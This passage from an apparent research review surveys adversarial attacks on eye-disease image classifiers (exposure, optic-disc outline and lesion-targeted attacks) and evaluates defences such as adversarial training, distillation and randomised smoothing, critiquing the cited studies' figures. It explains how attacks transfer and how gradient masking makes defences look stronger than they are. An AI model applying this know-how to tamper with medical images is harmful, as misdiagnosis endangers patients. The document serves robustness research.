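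The kernel version is also sensitive to its settings. With the three pyramid levels and 3-by-3 kernels used in the table, the success rate from ResNet50 to MobileNet was 84.6%. It fell to 25.2% with five levels, and to 36.5% with three levels and 5-by-5 kernels. An attacker who can't test settings on the target would have no obvious way to know which ones will work.

Cheng and colleagues don't define the denominator of their success rate, so it may include photographs that the networks graded wrongly before any attack. This probably matters little, because at least one attack on each of the three networks had a success rate below 8%, and a rate that low can include few errors made before the attack. A bigger problem is that any change of grade counts as a success, whether or not it affects the referral.

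In this experiment, FGSM fooled ResNet50 on only 11.0% of photographs, even in a white-box attack with a limit of 32/255. By contrast, Ma and colleagues' FGSM attack made a ResNet-50 retinopathy classifier wrong almost every time with a change of 1/255 or less. Their classifier had two classes instead of five, and a very large single step may overshoot, but the gap is big enough to cast some doubt on how well the standard attacks were set up.

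### Image quality

Curl and colleagues recommend reporting perturbation strength, image quality and transfer together with the success rate. The success rate alone is not enough to compare the smooth and kernel versions of the exposure attack, which have almost the same white-box success rate but produce very different images.

Cheng and colleagues measured image quality with two metrics, SSIM and BRISQUE. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the altered image with those of the original, and identical images score 1. BRISQUE uses only the altered image, and a lower score means a more natural-looking image. The smooth version's SSIM was 0.97 or higher across the settings they tried, compared with at most 0.7 for the kernel version and 0.95 for the best standard attack. Both exposure attacks scored around 20 on BRISQUE, better than all six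 standard attacks.

An SSIM as low as 0.7 can come from brightening a photograph, with every vessel and lesion still there. Doubling every pixel value, if none exceeds the maximum, doubles both the average brightness and the contrast. Each contributes a factor of 2 × 2/(1 + 2²) = 0.8 to the score, ignoring two small constants in the formula, so the SSIM falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. By the same calculation, brightening the whole photograph by about 19% gives 0.97. Cheng and colleagues say that the kernel version tends to overexpose the photograph, which would account for much of its low score.

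The low score still complicates the comparison of transfer rates. Cheng and colleagues chose settings meant to give all the attacks similar image quality, but their two measures of quality disagreed. On SSIM, several standard attacks changed the photograph less than the kernel version did, so some of the kernel version's success against other networks may come from making a bigger change.

BRISQUE's developers based it on everyday photographs. A good score means that an image lacks the noise and distortion that spoil such pictures, but an ophthalmologist might still not accept it as a normal retina. Cheng and colleagues report no review by ophthalmologists, so the attack hasn't passed the plausibility test. They also didn't run the photographs through a gradability check, which might stop an overexposed photograph from reaching the classifier.

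### Attacks on the outline of the optic disc

Zbrzezny and Grzybowski's review describes two other attacks, which target the software that outlines the optic disc. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) introduced the adaptive segmentation mask attack, and Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a multi-scale successor.

Both experiments attacked U-Net, a network widely used for medical segmentation, which means labelling every pixel in an image. Here the labels are "disc" and "not disc", and together they form a mask. An attack on a classifier only has to change one output, but an attack on segmentation has to control thousands of labels at once. The resulting mask also has to be believable, since one full of holes would alert anyone who saw it. In the adaptive attack, the attacker chooses a realistic mask and looks for a change to the photograph, mostly invisible to people, that makes U-Net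 output that mask.

Shao and colleagues combined this method with changes to the network's internal features and used gradients from more than one scale. Their attack repeatedly adjusts the photograph until the predicted mask is close to the target mask. It measures the difference with binary cross-entropy, a standard loss that increases as each pixel's predicted probability gets further from the desired label. According to the review, their attack outperformed the original on an optic disc dataset.

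The review doesn't describe either attack changing a glaucoma diagnosis. For that to happen, the software would have to use the outline in its decision, usually by calculating the cup-to-disc ratio, and the new outline would have to move that ratio across the referral threshold. For a disc 200 pixels high with a cup of 100, an attack that affects only the disc has to shrink its outline to about 154 pixels to raise the ratio from 0.5 to 0.65. Hiding glaucoma is harder because the outline would have to extend far outside the disc's visible edge. With a cup of 140 pixels, the ratio is 0.7, and the disc's outline would have to grow from 200 to 280 pixels to lower it to 0.5.

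The effect also depends on the cup's outline. Some software locates the disc, crops the photograph around it and then locates the cup inside the crop. A false disc outline could therefore shift the cup's outline too, and the two errors might add up or cancel out. Finally, the error would affect a diagnosis only if doctors didn't catch it with other glaucoma tests, such as those for eye pressure and the field of vision.

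Measures of overlap between masks can't show whether any of this would happen. If an attack moves a round disc outline, 200 pixels across, sideways by 50 pixels, the area shared by the true and false outlines is only about 52% of the area they cover together, but the disc's height and the vertical cup-to-disc ratio don't change. If the attack instead squashes the outline from top and bottom to a height of 154 pixels, the overlap is 77%, but the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.65. The second attack looks weaker when measured by overlap, but it is the one that might get a healthy person referred.

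These attacks rely only partly on eye anatomy. The target mask has the shape of a real optic disc, so the attacker needs to know what one looks like. But the attacker computes the changes to the photograph from the network's gradients, as in other attacks, and could use the same method to target the outline of a tumour or a kidney.

### Stabilized Medical Image Attack

*Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* (Qi, Gong and colleagues, 2021) describes another attack that Zbrzezny and Grzybowski list as designed for ophthalmology. The attack builds the perturbation in rounds, using a loss with two terms.

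The deviation term measures how far the network's prediction is from the correct label. Like FGSM and PGD, the attack tries to make this distance as large as possible. In each round, it also smooths the attacked image and runs it through the network again. The stabilisation term, which is new, measures how much the prediction changes after smoothing, and the attack aims to keep this change small.

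Suppose a perturbation raises the classifier's estimated probability of disease for a healthy eye from 5% to 90%. If smoothing the attacked photograph brings the probability back down to 10%, the attack has found a narrow peak, where a slight shift undoes the effect. If the smoothed photograph still scores 85%, the area around it is fairly flat. The stabilisation term steers the attack towards flat areas, so each round starts from a more dependable position than the deviation term alone would give. Such a perturbation might also survive the shrinking that clinics' software applies to large photographs, although that depends on how similar the shrinking and the smoothing are.

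Both terms work on any image and any classifier, so the attack is not specific to eyes. According to the abstract, it is meant to produce perturbations consistently across different kinds of medical images, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and fundus photographs. Qi and colleagues did test it on retinopathy, using APTOS and Kaggle photographs and a ResNet-50 combined with a second type of network.

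The remaining method in the same part of the review, by Yao and colleagues (2021), is also general. It helps an attack evade detectors by making the network's internal activity on an attacked image resemble its activity on normal images. Yao and colleagues tried it on fundus photographs, but it uses no knowledge of the retina.

### Attacks aimed at lesions

The anatomy test suits attacks that concentrate on signs of disease better. Ma and colleagues predicted that such attacks might escape detection, which gave attackers a reason to try changing only the lesions.

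Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, tried this on APTOS photographs and on close-up photographs of skin. Their method uses a U-Net to outline lesions and then allows changes only inside the outlines. A second network, the generator, produces the perturbation. They trained the generator against a substitute classifier with a loss made of three parts:

L = −L_adv − L_CAM + 0.5 × L_LBP

Training minimizes this loss. L_adv is the classifier's usual loss, and L_CAM measures how much the attack changes a heat map of the areas that support the correct label. Both terms have minus signs, so training favors attacks that cause wrong answers and change the heat map a lot. Li and colleagues included L_CAM because different networks tend to rely on similar features, so disrupting those features should help the attack transfer between networks.

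The last part, L_LBP, protects texture by penalising changes to each pixel's local binary pattern, which records which of the eight neighbours are at least as bright as the pixel. Brightening a whole area by the same amount leaves the pattern unchanged, but lowering one neighbour from 101 to 99 beside a pixel at 100 changes it. The term thus discourages fine noise while permitting smoother changes. As printed, however, each comparison is a yes or no, which has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The generator learns by gradient descent, so it would need a smoother version of the term to learn from it.

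Li and colleagues used VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet and Inception V3 as both substitutes and targets. Across these combinations, their attack's average success rate on APTOS was 90.30% with five grades and 89.00% with two classes. With five grades, the average was 92.63% for attacks computed on Inception V3, 91.14% for VGG16 and 86.25% for DenseNet. Ordinary PGD did about 2 points better on DenseNet. Overall, their attack beat the best competing attack by only 4.54 points with five grades and 2.05 points with two classes. The competing attacks included PGD and the stabilized attack, neither of which uses information about lesions.

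There is also reason to doubt that the successes on retinal images came from finding lesions. Li and colleagues trained the U-Net on outlines of skin lesions, and on skin it matched experts' outlines well, with an average Dice score of about 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. But a skin photograph usually shows one dark patch near the middle, while a diseased retina may have dozens of tiny dots and pale specks, so there is little reason to expect a network trained on skin lesions to find retinal ones.

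The U-Net's lesion outlines probably included a good deal of healthy retina, perhaps most of it, which would make the attack much like an ordinary one. About half of the APTOS photographs show no retinopathy, so a correct outline of their lesions would be empty, and an attack confined to it would change nothing. An average success rate of 90% is therefore very hard to reach with correct outlines, unless the test left out healthy eyes. Repeating the test with an expert's outlines would show how much of the success remains.

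Other details make the figures hard to use. The paper gives the perturbation limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these limits are about 2.5 and 25 steps out of 255. For the two-class test, Li and colleagues say they sorted the images into "benign" and "malignant", terms that apply to skin tumours and not to retinopathy, so it is unclear which grades counted as disease. Their success rate also counts photographs that the target network would have misclassified without an attack, because the formula requires only that the substitute network classified them correctly beforehand.

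*LASGA* (Zeng and Pun, 2025) presented an attack specifically on retinopathy grading at a bioinformatics conference in December 2025. Its full title describes the attack as "lesion-aware" and "saliency-guided", which places it under the anatomy test. Combining the two makes sense because the areas a saliency map highlights may barely overlap with the lesions a doctor looks for. In the experiment on RETFound, painting over the lesions that software had found changed the diagnosis of almost no photographs, so an attack confined to lesions might have little effect on a model like that one.

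An accurate lesion attack could hide disease or change its grade, but it couldn't cause false alarms, because a healthy retina has no lesions to alter. To cause a false alarm, an attacker would have to add something to the image that the network would process as a lesion.

Diffusion models can add such features. In *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, Medghalchi and colleagues (2025) used a text-guided diffusion model to attack breast ultrasound classifiers. They adjusted only the model's early steps, which saved time and made subtle, broad changes instead of visible specks. On three ultrasound datasets, their attack outperformed existing ones and produced more natural-looking images.

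A similar attack seems feasible on fundus photographs, since Ilanchezian and colleagues have already used diffusion models to generate convincing ones. But a diffusion model trained on diseased retinas may add realistic haemorrhages. The classifier would then be reading a forged photograph correctly, as it would with a healthy eye blurred to look like cataract, and making the classifier more robust wouldn't help.

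### Judging plausibility

Overexposure raises the same problem less obviously. Suppose an exudate has a pixel value of 200 and the retina around it has a value of 140. Doubling the exposure gives 400 and 280, but an ordinary image file can't store values above 255, so both become pure white and the exudate disappears. A doctor would miss it too, so a photograph that has lost its lesions this way is not an adversarial example by the usual definition.

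In a good plausibility test, ophthalmologists therefore judge whether a photograph looks real and whether it is good enough to grade, then grade it without seeing the original or the classifier's answer. An overexposed photograph might look real but be ungradable, in which case a careful clinic would take another. If the ophthalmologists can grade it but give it a lower grade than the original, the exposure has hidden some of the disease. The classifier alone is at fault only if they accept the photograph and give it the same grade as the original, but the classifier changes its answer.

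Ilanchezian and colleagues asked experts to pick out generated fundus photographs, which tested only whether the images looked real. The photographs were meant to show a different diagnosis, so the researchers didn't need to check whether doctors would keep the old one. That check is essential for the exposure attack. A handful of graders and a few hundred photographs, half of them altered, would be enough to find out in how many of the kernel version's successful attacks a doctor would still have made the right diagnosis.

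## Literature reviews and the missing ophthalmic attack algorithms

In May 2023, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski concluded that nobody had developed attack algorithms for the various kinds of eye image. Yet they listed four specialised attacks in ophthalmology and missed an attack from 2020 that was more closely tied to eye images than most of those four. Whether their conclusion holds depends on what counts as an attack designed for eye images.

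### How the 2023 review searched

Zbrzezny and Grzybowski started from the paper by Ma and colleagues and searched Google Scholar, Google and PubMed for open-access papers. They paired six terms ("ophthalmology", "ophthalmic image", "retina", "retinal image", "fundus" and "fundus image") with "adversarial attacks" and "attacks". They say their review covers the period after 2018, but their history begins with two experiments from 2018.

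None of the search terms names a disease, OCT or the slit lamp. The search could find most OCT papers anyway, because they usually mention the retina. It did find the experiment by Hirano and colleagues. But it could miss a paper on slit-lamp photographs of cataract, which might mention neither the retina nor the fundus. The review gives no count of the papers found or rejected, so readers can't check what the search missed.

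The restriction to open-access papers is a more obvious weakness, since many medical and engineering journals charge for access. But it doesn't explain why *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* is missing, because Cheng and colleagues put the paper online for free in September 2020. Its abstract contains both "retinal fundus images" and "adversarial attack". Perhaps the paper came too far down the search results, or the reviewers saw it and left it out.

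### Four specialised attacks

The review lists seven standard attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, speckle noise and universal perturbations. I-FGSM and BIM are two names for the same method, so only six are distinct. The four specialised attacks are the two that produce false outlines of the optic disc, the one by Yao and colleagues that evades detectors, and the stabilised attack.

The titles of all four papers refer to "medical" or "biomedical" images, and none mentions the eye. In *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks*, Qi and colleagues adapted their general method to each task by changing ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change, from 0.05 for outlining lungs in CT scans to 0.00005 for grading retinopathy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the retinopathy limit is about a hundredth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so saving the altered photograph as one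 would erase almost all of the change.

The standard list includes speckle noise, even though it imitates noise that real scanners produce. The two lists therefore don't separate attacks that use knowledge of the eye from those that don't.

Zbrzezny and Grzybowski also contradict themselves. They introduce the four attacks as designed specifically for ophthalmic images, then say that no such algorithms have been developed yet. In their conclusions, they write that several researchers have created new attacks specifically for ophthalmic image processing.

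Their introduction may explain this. In it, they ask for new attacks on "specific sorts of pictures, such as fundus or anterior segment images" (the anterior segment is the front of the eye, including the lens). They may therefore count only attacks that use something particular to one kind of eye image. By that standard, the stabilised attack and the method for evading detectors don't qualify, and the two outline attacks come closer only because they aim for a realistic optic disc.

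On this reading, the conclusion is fair for the four attacks on the list. It was too strong as a statement about all research up to 2023, because the smooth version of the exposure attack imitates a common fault in fundus photographs. But that attack covered only one kind of image and was tested on only one disease. It would have been more accurate to conclude that most kinds of eye image, including OCT scans and slit-lamp photographs, had no attack designed for them.

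### Later reviews

General attacks continued to dominate after 2023. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* cites a survey which found that most attack research on medical images used MRI scans, X-rays and close-up photographs of skin. Researchers mostly chose gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD, and usually compared new attacks with them. The eye example in *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024) is an FGSM attack with ε = 0.02, computed on one classifier for referable retinopathy and used against another. In 2025, Li and colleagues still complained that many researchers apply attacks developed for everyday photographs directly to medical images and overlook differences in size and texture.

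Researchers have made some progress on two other gaps that Zbrzezny and Grzybowski identified. The pair had found no attacks on vision transformers that classify medical images. Curl and colleagues have since attacked such networks, though without first training them on the medical images. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski also hoped to compare all the attacks in their review on a common set of images. Li and colleagues did part of this by running the stabilised attack and five general attacks on APTOS photographs. The stabilised attack's success rate fell by about 5% to 30% against a different architecture, so designing it for medical images did not make it transfer reliably.

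Alex Liew and Sos Agaian make the most detailed call for eye-specific attacks in *Comprehensive Survey of OCT-Based Disorders Diagnosis*, published in August 2025. None of the 12 other surveys they compare with theirs suggests research into adversarial attacks. They write that tests of OCT classifiers under attack remain limited and that most attack research uses generic methods. They want attacks that account for speckle, depth and retinal layers, and that make changes a doctor would find plausible.

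Liew and Agaian also point out that a full OCT examination is three-dimensional, with 19 to 61 cross-sections per examination in one dataset they describe. They call attacks on such volumes largely unexplored. The experiments on the Kermany dataset attacked single cross-sections, so the change to one scan didn't have to match the scans on either side. An attacker who drew a false pocket of fluid into a full examination would have to continue it through several neighbouring scans, or a doctor looking through them would notice.

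The largest recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease* (Alharbi, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), doesn't consider attacks. It appeared in October 2026 in the *Journal of Clinical Medicine*, which had also published the 2023 review. Alharbi and colleagues screened 12,762 records and included 270 studies published up to August 2026. They recorded accuracy, agreement, effects on workflow, usability, trust and safety, but had no category for robustness to adversarial attacks or other perturbations. They don't cite the 2023 review or any other paper whose title mentions adversarial attacks.

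The absence of attack studies from the review's 270 is partly a result of its selection rules. The review included only studies that evaluated AI for a clinical purpose, such as screening or predicting the response to treatment, so an experiment that only attacked a classifier would probably not have qualified. Attack studies may still exist, but a hospital could read the most comprehensive recent review of eye AI without learning that attacks are possible.

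The closest the review comes to assessing robustness is external validation, which means testing a system on data from a source not used to develop it. Alharbi and colleagues confirmed external validation in 130 of the 270 studies, or 48%. Such testing can reveal problems with unfamiliar cameras or patients, but it measures average performance on images no one has tampered with. Only two of the studies measured safety or potential harm.

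### What researchers have tested by late 2026

In this table, "filled" means several experiments have measured the effect on a working classifier. "Partly filled" means the evidence covers only one kind of image, one part of the software or some features of the eye. For the last column, doctors must have graded attacked images without seeing the originals.

| Disease | General attacks | Ophthalmic-specific attacks | Clinicians' judgement of attacked images |
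|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | Filled | Partly filled: exposure and lesion attacks on fundus photographs | Empty |
| Macular degeneration | Partly filled: OCT scans only | Empty | Empty |
| Glaucoma | Partly filled: a severity grader and software that outlines the optic disc | Partly filled: false disc outlines, with no measured effect on diagnosis | Empty |
| Cataract | Empty | Empty | Empty |

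An unpublished company test, or a paper in a subscription journal, could still fill one of the empty cells.

The attacks on retinopathy classifiers are only partly specific to retinopathy, because the exposure attack only loosely imitates real camera faults and Li and colleagues used a lesion detector trained on skin images.

The cells for cataract are empty partly because there is little clinical research for attack studies to build on. Only three of the 270 studies in the review by Alharbi and colleagues were mainly about cataract or the lens, compared with 82 on diabetic eye disease.

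The empty last column is harder to excuse, because many of these studies depend on assuming that doctors would not be fooled or would not notice anything wrong. Cheng and colleagues measured image quality because doctors or other staff would throw out a badly altered photograph, but they used the automatic scores SSIM and BRISQUE rather than asking doctors. Li and colleagues also relied on SSIM.

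The glaucoma specialists in Seoul and the experts in Ilanchezian and colleagues' study judged altered eye images, but neither group had to say whether an attacked image still showed the original disease.

### Does the gap matter?

The lack of attack algorithms designed for the eye matters little for an undefended classifier, because someone with access to the model can already reverse its diagnoses with general attacks. Finlayson and colleagues' PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0%, which an eye-specific attack could not lower further. The smallest successful perturbations are invisible, so an attacker who can alter the file does not need to disguise them as a camera fault. Li and colleagues also gained little extra success on APTOS by targeting lesions.

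The gap matters more once developers defend their classifiers. A defence against general attacks usually covers changes up to some small ε, such as 8 steps out of 255. Poor exposure and blur can both change an image by far more than that, so a classifier could pass every test within the limit and still fail on an overexposed photograph. Cheng and colleagues make a similar argument for their attack, saying that the noise added in standard attacks doesn't occur in everyday life and can't help researchers study real faults such as poor exposure.

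Attacks specific to ophthalmic images may also be more useful to someone who can't inspect the model. The kernel version of the exposure attack transferred better than the standard attacks in most of Cheng and colleagues' tests, though part of that advantage may come from changing the photograph more.

Results on chest X-rays suggest that an attack can do more damage without changing the image more visibly. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the performance of several classifiers to close to chance. An attack that used an image-generating model did the most damage overall, and its images looked most like the original X-rays. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on eye images.

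A good objection to building more attacks of this kind is that, if the aim is to find out how a classifier copes with realistic changes, researchers could test it on those changes without an attacker. *FGR-Net* leans towards this view. After attacking its own gradability classifier with PGD, the paper suggests that it would be helpful to consider accidental changes, such as those caused by new equipment, calibration or the way staff take the photograph.

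A classifier's performance can drop sharply on new patients even without an attacker. Alharbi and colleagues describe a comparison of six services that build classifiers automatically. One of them, Google Vertex AI, had an AUC of 0.380 for referable retinopathy on patients from an outside institution, which is worse than guessing. Other services scored 0.93 to 0.94.

But ordinary tests can miss rare combinations of faults that an attack would find. Researchers could measure how exposure varies across a few thousand clinic photographs, then test a classifier on random exposures from that range and on the most damaging exposure within it. If accuracy were 90% on the random exposures and 85% on the most damaging ones, ordinary tests would be nearly enough. If accuracy on the most damaging ones fell to 40%, the classifier would have a serious weakness to exposures that real cameras produce, and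 neither a random test nor a PGD test with a small ε would have revealed it.

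## Trials of defences

### Adversarial training

Most attempts to protect eye classifiers use adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ: (1/m) Σᵢ max L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ), where no value in x′ᵢ differs from xᵢ by more than ε

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change to each of the m training images that raises the loss L the most. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few rounds of PGD on each batch of images, update the network, and attack the next batch using the updated network.

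Every round of PGD needs its own gradient calculation, so training with it takes far more computation. In *GreenShield*, Qasaimeh, Ali and Abu Al-Haija (2026) trained an OCT classifier on batches of 32 scans. They attacked each scan with 7 rounds of PGD and separately with 10 rounds of BIM, then trained on all 96 images, including the originals. This took 32 × 17 + 96 = 640 gradient calculations per batch, 20 times as many as ordinary training. To save computing time, they dropped the random rotations and brightness changes they had used in ordinary training, which help a network cope with everyday variation.

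Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, as it did for Rodriguez and colleagues' ResNets. A larger ε, the limit on perturbation size, gives more protection but lowers this accuracy further.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transfer better to other models. If this holds for eye classifiers, a developer who publishes an adversarially trained model also helps attackers create more effective attacks on other classifiers.

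### Results on fundus photographs

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, by Xu and colleagues, tested standard adversarial training and two new versions of it. The retinopathy classifier was an Inception V3 network trained on Messidor photographs.

The first new version varies the attack so that the network doesn't learn to resist only one size of perturbation. It attacks about half of the training batches, choosing ε at random between 0.01 and 0.04 and the number of rounds between one and five.

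The second gives extra weight to photographs that the network gets wrong even without an attack. It adds a penalty for any difference between the network's probabilities on the clean and attacked versions, and multiplies this penalty by 1 minus the probability of the correct grade on the clean version. The same difference therefore counts eight times as much when that probability is 0.2 (a multiplier of 0.8) as when it is 0.9 (a multiplier of 0.1).

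The attack in this table is PGD with four rounds and ε = 4/255.

| Accuracy | Retinopathy | Melanoma | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, clean images | 89.0% | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| No defence, attacked images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Standard adversarial training, attacked | 25.0% | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| Varied perturbations, attacked | 31.1% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Extra weight on errors, attacked | 34.0% | 82.8% | not tested |

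The defences improved the retinopathy classifier, but even with the best one it misclassified two out of three attacked photographs. When the network used all four grades in Messidor's own labels, it did no better than random guessing with standard adversarial training.

Xu and colleagues don't report how accurate the defended classifiers were on clean photographs. This is a serious omission because the retinopathy classifier may have given every photograph the same grade. After training with varied perturbations, the rate at which it changed its answer when an image was blurred, rotated or altered in other everyday ways fell from 12.36% to 0.0%. They present this as a success, but a classifier that always gave the same grade would also score 0.0%. The accuracy of 31.1% under attack makes this explanation hard to rule out.

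Mukherjee, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Framework to Improve Adversarial Robustness for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, trained networks against universal perturbations. They took seven networks that graded APTOS photographs from 0 to 4 and computed one perturbation for each network, stopping once it changed more than 90% of that network's labels. They then trained each network further on photographs with its own perturbation added.

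They scored the networks with quadratic kappa, which measures agreement with the doctors' grades and penalises large errors more than small ones. A perfect score is 1 and chance agreement is 0. On clean photographs, the original networks scored between 0.81 and 0.86. Averaging the published results gives these scores on altered photographs:

| Average kappa | Before training on patterns | After training on patterns |
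|---|---|---|
| Each network against its own pattern | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Each network against the other six patterns | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Majority vote of all seven networks | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The second row matters most because the networks had not trained on those patterns. But the protection was uneven. EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.176 before training and 0.177 afterwards against the pattern computed on ResNet18.

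The abstract reports that kappa rose by up to 31.92. This matches the relative increase for one network and one pattern, where kappa rose from 0.0239 to 0.7870. It cannot be an absolute increase, because the maximum kappa is 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues appear to have tested the defended networks with patterns they had computed on the undefended ones. Their results therefore show resistance to those earlier patterns, but a real attacker could compute a new pattern on the defended network, as Hirano and colleagues did in their OCT experiment.

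### Results on OCT scans

Qasaimeh and colleagues wanted a robust classifier that needed little computing to run. They started with a 12-block vision transformer and removed the six blocks whose parameters had the smallest average gradients. This cut the computing needed per scan by about half and lowered accuracy only from 96.2% to 95.6%. They then trained the smaller network on a mix of clean scans and scans attacked with ε = 8/255, and then briefly on clean scans alone.

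The final network's clean accuracy was 92.5% on OCT-C8, a set of 24,000 scans in eight classes, about 3 points lower than before the last two stages. It scored 94.78% on OCTID, where the test used only 115 scans, and 89.20% on UCSD-3, which was held out for testing.

Qasaimeh and colleagues attacked the network with FGSM, PGD, BIM and a hybrid that takes one full FGSM step before continuing with PGD. They report that it resisted all four attacks better than three other small transformers did. The abstract gives accuracies on clean images but not under attack, for which it reports only a "significant reduction in attack success rates". That could mean a fall from 100% to 50%, which would still leave the classifier too unreliable for clinical use under attack.

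Qasaimeh and colleagues' most useful contribution may be a correction to how researchers apply ε, the limit on how much an attack can change each pixel. Networks pretrained on ImageNet expect rescaled pixel values, with an average subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation of about 0.23. If an attack adds ε after this rescaling, the original pixel changes by only about 0.23 × ε, so a nominal 8 steps out of 255 becomes less than 2. Training on these weaker attacks gives less protection than the stated limit suggests, and testing with them makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Qasaimeh and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking the original pixels and making the rescaling part of the model.

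*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested several compact models on medical images, including OCT scans, and all of them did much worse under FGSM and PGD attacks. The paper's own model ranked first on average under FGSM and second under PGD, but the paper says this does not make it universally robust.

### A claim of 99% accuracy

*Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*, by Lal and colleagues, makes a much stronger claim, but the details of the paper don't support it. According to the abstract, 99% accuracy on fundus photographs "prone to adversarial attacks" proves that the defence is robust.

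The dataset began as 1,000 Kaggle photographs in three classes of retinopathy, with no healthy eyes. Lal and colleagues flipped and rotated them to make 6,497 images. They don't say whether they split the photographs into training and test sets before making the copies. If they didn't, the test set may have contained copies of photographs used in training.

They used three attacks: FGSM, DeepFool (which looks for the smallest change that crosses the nearest decision boundary) and speckle noise. The speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random amount:

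S = I + n × I

Here I is the original image and n is random noise with an average of 0. The paper describes the noise as uniform, with a default variance of 0.5. A pixel with a value of 100 could then become anything from 0 to about 222, which anyone would notice. The noise also doesn't depend on the classifier, so it tests performance on poor images rather than resistance to an attacker. It's therefore strange that the undefended network got only 10% of the speckled photographs right, when guessing among three classes would give about 33%.

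Adversarial training on a mixture of all three attacks gave an accuracy of 92%, but the test mixed clean and attacked photographs, so this figure does not show the accuracy on attacked photographs alone. The network trained on clean and FGSM photographs was also tested on a mixture of the two, and scored 62%. If half of the test photographs were clean and the network classified all of those correctly, its accuracy on the attacked half was 24%.

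The 99% figure comes from a second defence, feature fusion, which combines the features learned by a neural network, DarkNet-53, with three sets of hand-designed measurements of texture and edges, and passes them all to a simpler classifier. This system scored 99.5% to 99.9%, depending on the type of classifier, compared with 79.6% to 90.3% for DarkNet-53's features alone. Lal and colleagues don't report separate results for clean and attacked photographs. More importantly, they computed the attacks on DarkNet-53 and never attacked the combined system. Shah and colleagues similarly tested their hybrid only with perturbations made for another network.

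### Gradient masking

Running FGSM or PGD directly on the combined system would not have been enough to test its robustness either. One of its hand-designed measurements, the local binary pattern, depends on yes-or-no comparisons between neighbouring pixels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every comparison the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. This problem, called gradient masking, makes the attack fail even though the classifier may be as easy to fool as before.

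The made-up linear classifier, whose score for a healthy eye rose from −3 to 2.9 when every value changed by one step in 255, shows how misleading gradient masking can be. If every score is multiplied by 100, the classifier makes the same decisions, because no score changes sign. The healthy eye now scores −300, and its probability of disease is so close to zero that ordinary 32-bit software stores it as exactly zero. The gradient of the loss also becomes zero, so FGSM and PGD barely change the score and the classifier appears robust. An attacker who computes the change on the original version will still raise the score from −300 to 290.

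Defensive distillation works in nearly this way. Developers train a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, dividing the second network's scores by a large number during training. They remove the division when they deploy the network, so its scores become very large. Carlini and Wagner defeated this defence in 2016. Yet according to Qasaimeh and colleagues, Bharath Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that distillation protected a fundus classifier better than adversarial training did, cutting the success rates of two attacks by 60% and 82%. If the 2022 study used standard distillation, gradient masking is the most likely explanation.

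An adaptive attack is designed to get around a particular defence. An attacker facing the local binary pattern could replace each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. An attacker facing a detector of attacked images would have to fool the detector and the classifier at the same time. Plain adversarial training adds no component to get around, so a strong white-box attack computed afresh on the trained network already meets most of the requirements for an adaptive attack.

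By that standard, Qasaimeh and colleagues ran the best test of the four. They attacked the defended network directly, restarted PGD from three random points, and tried perturbations computed on the original 12-block transformer. They also argue that their network does not mask gradients, because its loss rose and its accuracy fell as ε grew. A network with partial masking could still pass that check, although the multiplied linear classifier would fail it.

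ViT-Small, one of Qasaimeh and colleagues' comparison networks, did well against PGD and BIM but badly against FGSM. This is backwards, because PGD searches the same range of changes more thoroughly and should do at least as much damage. They attribute this to overfitting to the attacks used in training, but it is also a typical symptom of gradient masking.

The researchers had too little computing power to run the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool or AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one needing no gradients. The omission matters for a small network. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that lightweight models kept only 0% to 7% accuracy under AutoAttack on skin images.

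The other three trials were weaker. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed their attack on the defended networks, and four rounds of PGD is a mild test anyway. Mukherjee and colleagues apparently reused old attack patterns, and Lal and colleagues did not attack the combined system. Riza Rizky and Suyanto's glaucoma defence needs testing with an adaptive attack, for the same reason a detector does.

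### Certified robustness

A defence that withstands every attack tried against it may still fail against a better one. Certified robustness removes that doubt by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. Randomised smoothing is the method that works best with large networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

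The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) explains that Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. From the votes, the software calculates p, a cautious lower estimate of how often noisy copies get the winning answer. If p is above 0.5, no perturbation with a straight-line (L2) length below R can change the answer:

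R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

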